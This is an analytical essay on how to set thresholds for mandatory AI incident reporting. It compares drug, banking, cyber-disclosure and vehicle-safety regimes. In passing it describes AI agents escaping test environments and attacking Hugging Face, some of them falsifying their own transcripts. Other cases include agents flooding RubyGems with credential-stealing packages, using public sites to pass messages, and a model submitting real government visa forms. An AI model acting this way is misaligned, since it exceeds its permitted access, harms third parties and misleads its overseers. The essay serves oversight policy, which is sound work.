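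Once a model is on sale, its developer may have too little information about the harm it causes. Wei and Heim describe how American authorities learn about pesticide harm from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, hospitals and state governments, because no single company sees all of it. An AI model can be just as widely used, and its developer may never hear that a customer's agent caused an accident. The medical device rule partly addresses this by requiring hospitals to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. California lets members of the public report AI incidents but doesn't require the businesses that use the models to do so.

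The hardest difference to overcome is that lists of named events usually depend on experience or a good theory of how things fail. Engineers can trace how a broken pump leads to a damaged reactor core, so they know which failures along the way should be reported by telephone. AI researchers disagree about how, or whether, a deceptive model would lead to a catastrophe. A list written today would probably include weight theft and break-ins, because those are familiar, and omit failures that no one has anticipated.

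The drug-trial rule partly avoids the need to know in advance what a new drug will do, because a reaction can qualify for reporting by differing from what the sponsor had predicted in writing. AI developers already publish safety reports describing how their models behave, so a regulator could compare later events with those reports. But a developer might not recognise a model's new behaviour as harmful, whereas a doctor can normally recognise a failing liver even if nobody expected it. And if a developer's predictions were vague, very few events would seem unexpected.

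## What happens when a reporting threshold is too low or too high?

FDA officials have found that most of the reports they receive under the drug-trial rule are of little use to them. The rule requires urgent safety reports only when a reaction is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, yet the agency's cancer-drug office alone received an average of 17,686 a year from 2006 to 2014. Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, reviewed a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found only 22 (14%) informative.

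*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes what was wrong with the others. More than half concerned reactions that the drug's reference documents already listed. Only 38 of the 160 met all three conditions, and 16 of those described events that doctors would expect in such patients anyway, such as a heart attack in a trial of people with heart disease. With a sample this small, the true share of informative reports could be from about 9% to 20%. Even at 20%, the office would have received around 14,000 uninformative reports in an average year.

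The FDA's written threshold wasn't especially low. The agency had tightened its definitions in 2010 to reduce useless reports, but the number of reports per trial application then rose slightly. Jarow and colleagues blamed liability risk, differences between countries' rules, and uncertainty about how many similar events justify a report. A legislature could therefore raise a threshold and still get just as many reports if companies think a needless report is safer than a missing one.

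Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, accepted that anxiety played a part in over-reporting, but he thought the main reason was that the analysis is hard, especially for a small company with no safety experts. He was speaking in WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), an interview hosted by a company that sells software for reducing safety notifications. To decide whether a drug is causing heart attacks, someone may have to compare how often they occur in treated and untreated patients, while forwarding each case takes no analysis. Temple worried that a real danger could go unnoticed because companies had "thrown everything over the wall".

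According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, the FDA issued guidance in December 2025 telling companies to review accumulating data across a drug's whole development programme. This should reduce the confusion about clusters of events, as long as small companies can find people to do the work.

### Crying wolf

American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering. The government can fine a bank for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of how banks respond to these incentives.

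In the model, a bank checks a transfer and either sees a warning sign or doesn't. The sign is right with probability δ, and a share α of all transfers are money laundering. Filing a report costs the bank c. If the government discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank F. A report doesn't show how suspicious the bank was, so officials can't tell a strong suspicion from a faint one.

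A transfer without a warning sign can still be laundering. The probability is:

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

The bank will report even this transfer once the fine it expects for silence exceeds the cost of a report:

β₀ × I × F > c

Here I is the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer. Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering, the sign is right 90% of the time, I is 5% and a report costs $100. Then β₀ is about 0.11%, and the expected fines for silence are:

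- with a $1 million fine: 0.00112 × 0.05 × $1 million = $56
- with a $10 million fine: 0.00112 × 0.05 × $10 million = $561

With the smaller fine, the bank reports only transfers that show the sign, and about one in 12 of those is laundering. With the larger fine, it reports every transfer, and one in 100 is laundering, so officials would do equally well by picking transfers at random.

The bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million. If the government doubles its investigations, so that I rises to 10%, that threshold falls to about $0.9 million. Takáts therefore concludes that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating more. A legislature afraid of an AI catastrophe would probably want to increase both fines and investigations. Takáts also suggests a fine-free period for banks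 with a good reporting record, or a fee for each report so that the bank bears some of the cost of having officials read it.

The American figures fit the model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports, raised its fines for failing to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they looked suspicious. The number of reports kept rising, from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019, according to Gao (2022).

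But these are national totals, and they could have moved together for other reasons, such as prosecutors changing their priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. It compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports, and almost all of the increase came from inspections that ended in some disciplinary action.

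Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk of every report, so Gara and colleagues could check whether the extra reports were useful. The average inspected bank filed about 1.6 more low-risk reports a quarter and 1.7 more high-risk ones, and the high-risk share didn't change significantly. Pressure from supervisors had produced more useful reports as well as more useless ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting up to a point and dilute it only beyond that, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. Supervisors didn't choose banks at random, so some of the difference could come from the kind of bank they inspected.

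Banks also had to rate the risk of their own reports. They rated about 65% of the reports high-risk, while officials put the figure at about half. After an inspection, the share that banks rated high-risk rose by around seven percentage points, but officials' ratings showed no such change. Gara and colleagues couldn't tell whether the banks believed their new ratings or wanted to look diligent. An AI regulator that asked developers to grade their own incidents would have the same difficulty.

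Letting companies judge what to report doesn't always lead to heavy reporting. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that most countries that replaced fixed reporting rules with assessments of risk received more reports of lower quality, but the Netherlands received fewer reports of higher quality. Unger and van Waarden credit Dutch legal institutions and culture. Gara and colleagues, summarising related work by the same pair, note that Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks, while American supervisors preferred harsh sanctions.

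### Filing just in case

The SEC's cyber rule had a materiality threshold from the start, and some companies over-reported anyway. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counts 26 companies that filed under Item 1.05, the mandatory heading for material incidents, between December 2023 and the end of 2024. Only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so later. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) suggests that companies may have feared the SEC would second-guess a decision not to file.

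Gerding's statement of May 2024 steered immaterial incidents to a voluntary heading, Item 8.01, partly to protect the value of the mandatory one. SEC staff then sent 14 letters about filings already made. Debevoise's counts show how companies responded:

| | Before the May 2024 statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory filings (Item 1.05) | 17 | 9 |
| Mandatory filings that identified a material impact at first | 2 | 5 |
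| Voluntary filings (Item 8.01) | 6 | 28 |

Companies disclosed about 4.5 incidents a month before the statement and about five a month after it. They kept disclosing, but moved their less serious incidents to a heading that investors could treat differently. The numbers are small, and hackers may have been more active in one period than in the other. Still, a second heading seems to have worked better here than the FDA's tighter definitions did for drug trials, perhaps because it gave nervous companies somewhere else to file.

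SEC staff's response to an early report from AT&T might reasonably lead companies to wait before reporting future incidents. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers. It filed under the mandatory heading before working out the financial effect. SEC staff questioned that choice and rejected AT&T's view that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose.

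The banking groups that want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05 say that, if the rule stays, they want explicit legal protection for what companies say in cyber disclosures, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). Such protection would reduce the fear that leads some companies to file defensively, but it could also protect careless statements.

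Companies also protect themselves by mentioning every risk in general terms. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in an annual report, and they point to well-known companies whose warnings were boilerplate. Investors can't learn much from warnings that are so common.

At the same time, some companies may have reported too little under the cyber rule. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer new filings than the growth in attacks would suggest, and those filings gave the bare minimum of detail. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* describes a poll of 200 security specialists in which 48% of security leaders said they had kept at least one material incident from their company's leadership in the past year. Executives can't judge whether an incident is material if nobody tells them about it.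 A security vendor ran the poll, though, so the figure deserves some suspicion.

### Talking a fault down

Companies usually over-report because they fear being punished for failing to report. Under-reporting often starts when employees can choose between a description of an event that creates a duty to report and one that lets them get on with their work.

General Motors (GM) sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, for instance under the weight of a heavy key ring. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash. GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2005. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that the engineers had classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety, partly because they hadn't understood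 that the slipped switch also disabled the airbags.

A carmaker has to tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. For years, GM's staff and committees discussed a faulty ignition switch without making that determination, and the company began its recall only in February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid a $35 million civil penalty, then the legal maximum, and in 2015 agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges that included hiding the defect from NHTSA.

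The criminal case covered concealment from 2012 onwards. In the earlier years, many of the people involved seem to have believed their label was accurate, and a penalty for lying does little to prevent honest mistakes. An AI developer deciding whether to describe an agent's behaviour as "deceptive" or "over-persistent" could make the same mistake in good faith.

NHTSA had also received complaints and crash reports about the cars, and in 2007 it considered opening an investigation but decided against it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that a single employee did the first screening of hundreds of consumer complaints a day and set aside about nine in ten. GM told NHTSA too little, and NHTSA also had more reports than it could examine properly.

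On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The regulator learned of the event promptly, but the reports left out the dragging, which was the worst part.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the Standing General Order required. But neither that report nor the fuller one ten days after the crash mentioned the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude to regulators, and a preoccupation with showing that the other driver had caused the accident.

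California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the suspension probably hurt the company more than any of the fines. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

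A trigger based on a list of events would have helped with GM's switch if "engine stalls while moving" had been on the list. It did help with Cruise, because NHTSA knew there had been a crash. But the form let Cruise describe the crash in its own words. A fixed question such as "Did the vehicle move after the first impact?" would have made it much harder to omit that movement, but someone has to think of the question beforehand, and before October 2023 it might have seemed unnecessary.

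Flagstar, an American bank, made a similar omission in a cyber disclosure. Attackers disrupted its online banking in January 2021, and on 25 January it told investors it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. Debevoise reports that Flagstar corrected the filing two weeks later and paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting the findings. The SEC also found that the bank had no guidance on who should judge materiality or which factors to consider.

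Companies also use exceptions in a law to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe research on state laws that excused companies from reporting a data breach if the data were encrypted. Some companies then didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This is some of the better evidence that the wording of a trigger affects how much harm people suffer, as well as how many reports an agency receives.

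### Counting events that nobody reported

Researchers can measure over-reporting by reading the reports, and Jarow and colleagues needed only 160 of the 17,686 to do so. Reading all of them would not have shown how many dangerous reactions companies had failed to report. To measure under-reporting, researchers need some other record of what happened.

Where there are records to check reports against, the gaps are often large. In 1986 the GAO found that less than 1% of hospitals' problems with medical devices were reported to the FDA, and that the more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. In 2015 the federal workplace safety agency began requiring employers to report every amputation and every injury that put a worker in hospital. It received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in the first year and thought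 employers might have failed to report half or more of these injuries.

Filed reports can be inaccurate. In 2021 Lalani and colleagues used software to search the text of the FDA's device reports for signs that a patient had died. They estimated that in 23% of the reports involving a death, the person filing had chosen another category, such as injury or malfunction. An official sorting the database by category would have missed about 31,500 deaths. *Study finds adverse reports inaccurate in cancer trials* (2009) describes a comparison with patients' original medical records that found adverse-event reports were too often incomplete and inaccurate.

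If two independent lists of the same kind of event exist, researchers can estimate how many events are on neither. Say that employers report 400 injuries, doctors report 500, and 200 appear on both lists. The doctors' list contains half of the employers' injuries, so it presumably contains half of all injuries:

total ≈ 400 × 500 / 200 = 1,000

The two lists together name only 700 people, so about 300 injuries are on neither. Rosenman and colleagues used this method in Michigan in 2006 to estimate that the national survey of employers missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. If doctors and employers both tend to record the worst injuries, the true total is higher than the estimate.

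Reporting systems can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database, which draws on at least ten reporting systems besides its main one. Pilots, airport staff and air traffic controllers can all report the same collision, and none of them has much reason to hide it.

There is usually no second list of near misses inside an AI laboratory to compare with the company's own. Outside evaluators, former employees and cloud providers might supply part of one, but they would mostly see different events from those the company logs. A state that receives four reports in a year therefore can't tell whether developers had four incidents or forty. Most of the missing events would be near misses. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If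 that ratio held for AI, four harmful incidents would imply up to 1,200 near misses, but nobody knows whether it does.

The published evidence probably exaggerates how common over-reporting is compared with under-reporting, because officials can see useless reports, but an unreported fault usually comes to light only after an accident as bad as those involving GM and Cruise. Those cases show that companies do play down faults, but not how often.

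### How many reports can the staff read?

The right threshold also depends on the agency's staffing. Pink Sheet's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace* reports that annual adverse-event reports to the FDA quadrupled over a decade.

Suppose an agency's staff can read 1,000 reports a year. Under a low threshold, the agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 50 are serious. If staff pick reports at random, they find about five of the serious ones. Under a higher threshold, the agency receives 800 reports, of which 35 are serious. Staff read them all and find all 35, but they never hear about the other 15.

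Now suppose the agency can sort the 10,000 reports before anyone reads them, and the sorting puts 45 of the 50 serious ones among the first 1,000:

| Threshold | Reports received | Serious reports received | Reports read | Serious reports found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, read at random | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | About 5 |
| High, all read | 800 | 35 | 800 | 35 |
| Low, sorted first | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 45 |

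The low threshold is better if sorting puts more than 35 serious reports in the first 1,000. Sorting that put 30 there would find six times as many serious reports as reading at random, but the higher threshold would still be better.

The result for the higher threshold also depends on companies being fairly honest and fairly good at judging what is serious. If they played down all but five of the 50 serious events, as GM did with its switch, the agency would find only five, no more than it would by reading at random. The missing events might also be the ones it most needed to hear about, because companies have the strongest reasons to play those down.

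Agencies have sorted reports by computer for years. The risk ratings that Gara and colleagues used combined an algorithm's output with analysts' own assessments. In the 2022 WCG interview, Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay of the FDA said that AI might pick out patterns for further analysis but couldn't replace clinical judgement. Language models have improved greatly since then. The FDA's June 2025 announcement of its internal AI system, Elsa, listed summarising adverse events among the uses but gave no figure for how many serious events the summaries missed.

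Software can now read 10,000 short reports with little difficulty, but it may still have trouble sorting them correctly, because it can only use what the company wrote. If a developer reports "a brief logging interruption during testing", neither a person nor a machine can tell that the model caused it. Low thresholds therefore work better with forms that ask for specific facts, though these take companies longer to complete. An AI regulator would also have to consider whether to use a developer's own model to sort reports about that developer's models.

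The software's sorting is hard to check. The 9,000 reports that nobody reads would include five serious ones if it works as well as in the example, but might include 40 if it works badly. Staff who read 100 of the rejected reports at random would most likely find no serious ones in either case. To tell the two cases apart, they would have to read about 1,000, which is a year's work, and could then expect to find four or five serious reports in the bad case and probably none or one in the good case. It would take less work to add 50 old reports that officials already know are serious and see where the software ranks them, but that would test only whether it recognises the kinds of failure officials have seen before.

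## Is a materiality limit proportionate for AI developers?

AI developers also worry that officials will receive so many incident reports that they will struggle to find the serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that overly broad definitions would have this effect. It thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and warns that broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings there.

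### Would a broad duty silence voluntary warnings?

In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Suppose an engineer at one company sees a model escape its test environment and wants to warn the other five. If the law requires companies to report such events and hers hasn't reported this one, her email is evidence against her employer, and a cautious lawyer would tell her not to send it.

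But if the company has already reported the event, the email reveals nothing new. A broad duty therefore discourages sharing mainly at companies that are breaking the rule or can't tell whether it applies to them. Companies that can't tell deserve some sympathy, and a legislature could help by protecting what companies tell each other. Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and anonymous reports to protect their reputations.

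The Forum reports that its sharing agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples. The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. It took a public scandal to make developers look for these incidents. But companies can't share what they haven't noticed, so this was partly a failure of detection, which a reporting duty alone wouldn't fix either.

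In its brief, the Forum calls for definitions that every company can apply in the same way, tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. It does not ask for a materiality test, and it criticizes vague terms because they leave each company to interpret them differently. That criticism applies to California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" at least as much as to any broad rule. The Forum's reasoning supports a short list of serious events rather than letting each company decide what matters.

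### Burden, secrets and leaks

In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces with a commentary. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the state laws, concentrate on the most severe risks and avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Under the plan, companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". They could redact their published reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

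The word "deployed" mattered six weeks later, when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal test. One of the models behind the agents was unreleased. OpenAI has since asked for more, calling on Congress in September to pass mandatory national rules that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Khan objects that a developer could fit almost anything into those three grounds for redaction. She suggests that developers give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy and that someone settle disputes about what the public may see. Giving the regulator that copy addresses most of the worry about trade secrets, since the regulator isn't a competitor.

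The worry that the government will fail to protect the information it collects is harder to answer. A file describing how models escaped from every major laboratory would be very useful to an attacker, and an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health portal in Australia. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want much broader reporting but accept that leaks are a real concern.

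A materiality limit would protect poorly against leaks because the most dangerous details are usually also the most material. It would keep trivial incidents out of the government's files, but not attack methods. Officials could instead learn what went wrong without storing the attack code. For example, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* is accompanied by a proposal that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, so investigators could examine it on the company's premises.

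The current American forms impose little burden, and OpenAI has voluntarily accepted a larger one. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a framework, announced in September 2026, under which the company aims to publish straightforward cases of misbehaviour within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. OpenAI set no timetable for complex cases. A company that can publish an account in six business days can presumably send one to a regulator in about the same time. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a more demanding deadline of 48 hours, which California's advisers recommended in November.

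### Material to investors, or to everyone else?

Strauss and colleagues want a limit based on the investor's point of view. They propose a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents that meaningfully affect a company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results. The company would also describe each year how it manages AI, and SEC guidance would give examples of material incidents. They prefer this to regulating by technical thresholds, which they consider arbitrary.

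The proposal isn't intended to reduce disclosure. *Quality over Quantity* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), an earlier version of it, cites with approval the view that companies should treat more things as material than they do now. The proposal would also have companies monitor safety metrics, such as how often users get around a model's safeguards, for changes that might require a filing.

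A 2026 Anthropic test shows how the investor's view can differ from the government's. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

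No customer lost service and Anthropic lost no money, so the only plausible reason to file an 8-K would have been compliance, since companies aren't supposed to send the government fictitious applications. Most lawyers would probably have advised against filing. But Anthropic told the government and then the public, and the White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. An investor would want to know about that response, so disclosing the incident made it more important to investors. A company that kept quiet could have argued, with some justification, that it had nothing material to disclose.

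The visa applications were embarrassing rather than dangerous. For a real danger, supporters of the proposal have a better argument, because *Basic* counts unlikely events if they are large enough. A small chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic is also a small chance of ruinous lawsuits. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Take a developer worth $50 billion and a flaw with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

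- expected harm to everyone: $1 trillion × 0.00001 = $10 million
- expected loss to shareholders, at most: $50 billion × 0.00001 = $500,000

Shareholders bear at most a twentieth of the total loss. $500,000 is also too little to change anyone's decision to hold shares in a company worth $50 billion. The investor's test therefore works worst for catastrophes, which the state laws were written to prevent.

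Whether a materiality limit is proportionate also depends on which developers must report to investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are public companies and already file 8-Ks, but an incident at an AI laboratory has to be very large to be material to a business of that size. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Anthropic has since filed to register a planned public share sale, and it would have to file 8-Ks once that registration took effect.

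To include developers that stay private, Strauss and colleagues would reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act. The act raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of income or wealth. Employees who received shares as pay don't count, and a fund that pools money from 300 investors counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count all 300. They would also require a company to register before raising more than, say, $1 billion privately. This would cover any frontier developer that relied on private money, but it would change the rules for many companies outside AI, so Congress might take years to agree on it.

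### The company as judge

Many researchers, campaigners and legislators want developers to report more than they do now. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked for more public information about incidents, and several senators agreed. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed a voluntary safety pledge as unenforceable (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026) and announced in November that they had done so (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

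Most of these people want more triggers and fuller reports. Few ask for a rule that developers must answer every possible question. LawAI comes closest to asking for one, since it would let California's Office of Emergency Services direct a developer to investigate specified questions after an incident.

The most familiar argument from critics of a materiality limit is that a company shouldn't decide for itself what to report. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes this argument about training data, objecting to AI companies deciding what the public gets to know about their systems. The objection is stronger for accidents, because they are more embarrassing than a list of datasets.

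In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and left roughly 17,000 posts on it. OpenAI knew but chose not to tell the public. Outside researchers disclosed the episode in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported OpenAI's explanation that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

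Both reasons have merit. Almost nobody used the wiki, and under the "total mix" standard a fact matters less if the reader already has others like it. That works for a reader who wants to know what the models can do, but one who wants to know how often they misbehave needs the repeated cases as evidence. OpenAI couldn't apply the test without deciding what its readers wanted to know.

The May episode at RubyGems, a software package registry, is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI notes that OpenAI didn't report this to the European AI Office, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain why.

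Some companies willing to hide an incident would also lie on a questionnaire, but many managers who would call an event minor would hesitate to sign a false "no". OpenAI has improved its procedure by letting any employee flag an incident for its safety teams, and it says it wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers. For now, though, OpenAI's own safety teams still decide whether to publish an incident.

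### Small events that add up

OpenAI's September disclosures included several incidents that look trivial on their own. In October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source for a claim uploaded a file to a public website and then tried to cite it. In April 2026, a group of agents that had trouble sharing files locally put the files on the internet instead, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Other models used software repositories or websites to pass information to each other.

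In each case, a model that couldn't finish its task with the tools it had been given used the public internet to get round the problem. The model in Anthropic's visa case did the same, going to a live website when its practice form failed. An official who had heard about the October upload, the April file-sharing and the first visa applications by the end of May might have asked developers to check how their test environments were connected to the internet, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That connection is easy to see in hindsight, but a person with 10,000 small incidents to look at will find many patterns, and most will lead nowhere.

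Under a materiality limit, each company would have assessed its own upload or form in isolation and probably not reported it. The Forum's voluntary channel could in principle have brought the uploads and forms together, but it has six members, and they choose what to share.

Another reason to ask all companies the same questions is that their answers can be compared. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state made reports mandatory and standardised because not all developers' voluntary reporting is consistent and sufficient. OpenAI warned that its published cases of model misbehaviour don't show how often it occurs, so nobody can tell from them whether its models misbehave more or less than a competitor's.

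Voluntary disclosure can make the more open company look worse. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. If every developer has to answer the same question, a company no longer looks unusually bad for admitting something.

A materiality limit works only if companies count incidents in the same way. One developer may search every test log with software while another waits for complaints, and the second will report fewer incidents. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A regulator could also ask how each company looked for incidents, which would help it interpret a suspiciously low number.

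### A count of failures and an account of one

Proportionality is a more orderly way to weigh these arguments. A demand must be suitable, meaning it helps achieve a legitimate aim, and necessary, meaning nothing less burdensome would achieve that aim as well. Its burden must also not be excessive for what it achieves, which lawyers often call balance. A demand can be clearly suitable and still fail one of the other two tests.

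Suppose a regulator wants to know whether developers are getting better at keeping models inside their test environments. It asks each developer to count every containment failure in the past year, meaning every test in which a model reached a computer, network or account the test was supposed to keep it away from.

The failure count is suitable if the regulator also asks how many tests the company ran. Twelve failures in 600 tests is 2%, while twelve in 60,000 is 0.02%. With both numbers, officials can see whether failures are becoming more common and which companies have the highest failure rates.

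To decide whether the count is necessary, the regulator has to consider methods that take less work. Checking a random sample is enough for common failures but not for rare ones. A developer with 60,000 tests could check a random 1,000. If 2% of all the tests had failed, the sample would contain about 20 failures and give a decent estimate. If one test in 10,000 had failed, there would be six failures altogether, and the sample would miss all of them about nine times out of ten.

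A materiality limit wouldn't achieve the same aim with less burden. If one company reports three material failures and another reports 30, the difference may come entirely from how they judge materiality. The regulator would learn something about each company's standards but very little about its containment.

The balance depends on how the developer keeps its records. If software flags 300 suspicious connections in a year and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each, the count takes 50 hours, and the total reveals almost nothing about how the models work. A developer without such software that has to read every log could need hundreds of times as long. Even then, a developer that can't tell whether its models have escaped arguably ought to find out for its own sake.

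The second demand is for a full account of one failure. For the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know, including:

- how hard the test environment was to escape from
- what prompts and incentives the models had received
- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public models
- how long OpenAI took to notice and stop the attack
- whether similar incidents had happened before

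The answers would clearly help a regulator prevent similar incidents, so the demand is suitable. A much shorter list of questions would not be enough, because the four items on California's form don't answer most of these. But the regulator doesn't need all the answers immediately. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident. The Frontier Model Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, so the two sides could probably agree on reporting in two stages.

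A full account of one failure might take 200 hours of engineers' and lawyers' time. That is a modest amount of work for understanding the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part and some falsified their own transcripts, but a lot for learning that a model opened a harmless web page because somebody had forgotten to block it. Requiring a full account of all 300 failures would be hard to justify, because the developer would have to spend 60,000 hours, or about 30 people's working time for a year, and most of the accounts would describe the same few mistakes.

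Somebody has to judge which failures are material, meaning important enough to require a full account. This need not be the developer, and even if it is, the developer need not decide before the regulator knows how many failures there were.

### What is one report worth?

A cost-benefit test puts the question of balance into dollars. Suppose that a certain kind of event, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, precedes a $1 billion harm once in 10,000 cases. A report lets officials or other developers fix the cause, which cuts that chance by 5%. The value of a report is the size of the harm, times the chance that it follows, times the reduction:

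- if harm follows once in 10,000 cases: $1 billion × 0.0001 × 0.05 = $5,000
- if harm follows once in 1,000 cases: $1 billion × 0.001 × 0.05 = $50,000

If a report costs $20,000 to write and read, it is worth the money in the second case but not in the first. The cost equals the expected benefit when harm follows once in 2,500 cases.

Nobody knows the true rate for AI incidents to within a factor of ten, and the 5% figure is also a guess. No incident from a leading laboratory has caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the rate can't be estimated from past cases. If it could plausibly be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the test can support either answer, and people on each side can choose the rate that suits them.

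Averaging over the higher and lower rates is of limited help in deciding whether to require the report, because the result depends on how likely the higher rate is, and reasonable people could put that chance at a quarter, a third or a half. At a third, the average value is exactly $20,000, so they should be indifferent. They should require the report at a half but not at a quarter.

The developer is also the wrong party to judge whether a report is worth its cost to society. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, a report worth $50,000 to society is worth $5,000 to the company, which could honestly conclude that the report wasn't worth writing if it cost more than that.

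The simple test also leaves out what early reports teach. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of incident reporting is to produce the information needed to judge a risk, so a law shouldn't demand that information before the first report. Their argument can be put into numbers. Suppose officials expect 1,000 of these events over the next few years and think there is a one in four chance that the higher rate is correct. The average value of a report is then:

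0.25 × $50,000 + 0.75 × $5,000 = $16,250

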